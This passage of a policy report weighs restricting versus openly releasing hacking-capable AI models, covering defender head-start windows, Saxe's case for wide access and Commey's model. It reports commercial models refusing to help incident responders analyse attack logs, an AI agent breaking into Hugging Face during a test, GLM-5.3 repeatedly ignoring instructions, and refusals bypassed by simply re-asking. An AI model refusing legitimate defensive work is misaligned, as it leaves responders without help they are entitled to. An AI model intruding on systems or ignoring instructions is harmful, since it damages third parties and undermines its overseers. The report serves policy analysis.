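For the slowest defenders, working twice as fast raises the chance of success from 32% to 52%, while doubling the window raises it only to 44%. Even with an unlimited window, their chance would be about 50%, because an adversary would often find a substitute first. Paying programmers to write and install fixes may therefore do more good than a longer delay. Commey suggests tying the end of a window to results, such as tested fixes and the number of systems protected, instead of setting a date in advance.

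The slow case looks realistic for open-source software. By November, maintainers had fixed at most 39% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them more than five months earlier, unless they fixed some without announcing it. An average repair time of about 11 months would produce that figure. Users then still have to install the fixes. Mozilla, which was repairing its own browser, was probably much closer to the fast case.

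Z.ai gave its trusted partners less than seven weeks with GLM-5.3. With the same λS, a window of that length gives fast defenders at most a 37% chance and slow ones 11%. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing its language model GPT-2 to release the largest version's weights.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. It treats an adversary as equally likely to find a substitute on any day, regardless of how long it has been looking, and assumes that one group's success does not affect the other's. It also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing, that the developer keeps to its schedule, that chosen defenders never leak the model, and that every fix works. The result describes one representative defender, so a 74% chance could mean that about a quarter of defenders are late.

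The independence assumption fits recent events worst. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, adversaries and defenders got a substitute on the same day, and both could roughly predict when such a release would come. If adversaries had no other route and the release came after exactly six months, fast defenders would succeed 86% of the time and slow ones 39%. These rates are somewhat more encouraging than those in the original example. But some outsiders used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, and a head start would not help defenders against attackers who got access that early.

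### Saxe's argument for wide access

The security writer Joshua Saxe thinks most restrictions make people less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Saxe argues that defenders may also gain more from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, while defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt new tools.

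Saxe recommends that developers make their strongest closed models widely available, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on monitored models, and they already have open-weight models that they can strip of safeguards and train further for hacking. Restricting the closed models would therefore mostly take good tools away from defenders.

Attackers have relied on monitored models more than Saxe expected. The extortionist, the Chinese spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates all used Claude, some of them for weeks before Anthropic stopped them. This evidence is biased, because AI companies see misuse of their own models and know little about what criminals do with downloaded ones. But it shows that monitoring does not deter everyone. Saxe was also writing on 1 July, when there had been no crisis, and the NCSC has since seen a marked rise in AI-assisted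 attacks.

Having more defenders and chips helps only if the organizations that need protection can use them, and a small waterworks cannot borrow a technology company's security staff. Saxe partly accepts this, since much of the essay urges defenders to use AI on neglected problems such as old software, exposed administration pages and accounts with too many privileges.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, for a different reason. If they don't, much of the democratic world may come to run Chinese models on its servers, where the models would carry out commands that could affect vital services. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that American releases would give attackers.

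That comparison is hard to check because Saxe doesn't estimate how likely a Chinese model is to have a hidden weakness. Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is some reason for caution about letting these models manage servers. An American company could try to meet the need with an open-weight model that is good at ordinary programming but poor at hacking. That would be difficult because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training in coding and reasoning.

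An incident in July better supports Saxe's general position. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. When the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because the commands looked like hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the sensitive records from outside AI companies.

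OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, as the main cause of the intrusion, so restricting a model to its developer's staff did not prevent harm in this case. But the incident doesn't show that publishing the weights would have been safer. Defenders could also solve the problem of refusals without a public release. Commey suggests giving identified responders an emergency mode or a vetted model to keep on their own machines.

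### Why a developer might still say no

The main argument for restricting a model is that the developer can reverse the decision. Anthropic could publish the weights of a restricted model next month, but Moonshot can never take back Kimi K3.1 Pro. This matters because tests miss some dangerous abilities that users discover after release. The developer of a closed model can then add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Attackers can keep using an old copy of an open-weight model even if its developer publishes a safer version.

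Restricting a model also gives defenders time, since Project Glasswing's members could search their software for flaws months before anyone could download a comparable model. It may slow competitors too, because they can't train their own models on the restricted model's answers.

Six months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, so delaying an open release has some value even if, as supporters of open release often argue, someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. That argument becomes less convincing if every developer relies on it. Z.ai's decision to give GLM-5.3 to partners first suggests that Chinese developers will not necessarily publish immediately if their competitors wait.

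Leaving the choice entirely to developers is unwise, because they can benefit from either restricting a model or releasing it. Commey points out that a company that sells access keeps its subscribers and its control of the market whether or not restriction improves security, so it may restrict too much. Publishing the weights can win a company users and weaken a competitor's product, while the harm from attacks falls on others, so a company may also release too much. A developer that says it is restricting a model to give defenders time could support that claim by publishing how many systems defenders had repaired and how long the repairs took.

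Developers could compromise by publishing the weights with safeguards built in. Skilled attackers can remove these, but casual misusers may give up at the first refusal. In Commey's model, this is better than release without safeguards if the misuse it deters outweighs the legitimate work it hinders. The main example assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The safeguards on current open-weight models seem to deter far less than 62%, so this compromise will add little protection until developers can build safeguards that last. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

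### Casual misuse, repair and irreversible harm

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing weights with safeguards.

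When Commey assumed little casual misuse, controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 38.2% when there was a great deal of it. Restriction does most to stop people who have no other way to get the capability, so a developer deciding about a model needs to know how many such people there are and how much they could do with it. There may be few if using the model still takes years of training or many expensive chips, but very many if it can turn a short request into a working attack.

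The faster defenders can repair flaws, the stronger the case for giving them a head start and then releasing the model. Governments can help speed up repairs even if they have no say over the model. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that is meant to check reports of flaws found with AI, decide which are most urgent and send them to the people who can fix them. It has begun to receive and prioritise reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how much faster repairs would be. A six-month head start would protect far fewer people in biology, where defences take much longer to put in place.

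Irreversible damage counts against release. Commey treats it as a single cost at the time of release, which the yearly benefits have to outweigh. Suppose publishing a model carries a 1% chance of another attack like NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $100 million. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, release would have to bring net benefits of $35 million a year to be worthwhile. Better protection for thousands of companies could plausibly be worth that much.

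If releasing a model created a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives, and those deaths would be irreversible. The benefits to medicine would have to be enormous to justify release, and giving vetted users access could provide many of them without publishing the weights.

The right choice can also change after a developer decides. Once adversaries have an adequate substitute, withholding the original model no longer denies them the capability, but it may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey recommends reviewing a restriction whenever a comparable foreign model appears, the cost of running such models falls sharply, or defenders fail to install the promised protections.

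By that standard, Anthropic's restrictions on a model as capable as Mythos 5 were due for review in December 2026. Criminals with enough hardware could download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping Mythos 5 from a small hospital's security contractor would do little to protect the hospital from network attacks. Restrictions on stronger models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, were easier to justify because no open-weight model had yet matched them. The NCSC expects one to do so during 2027, so defenders have roughly a year at most before that happens.
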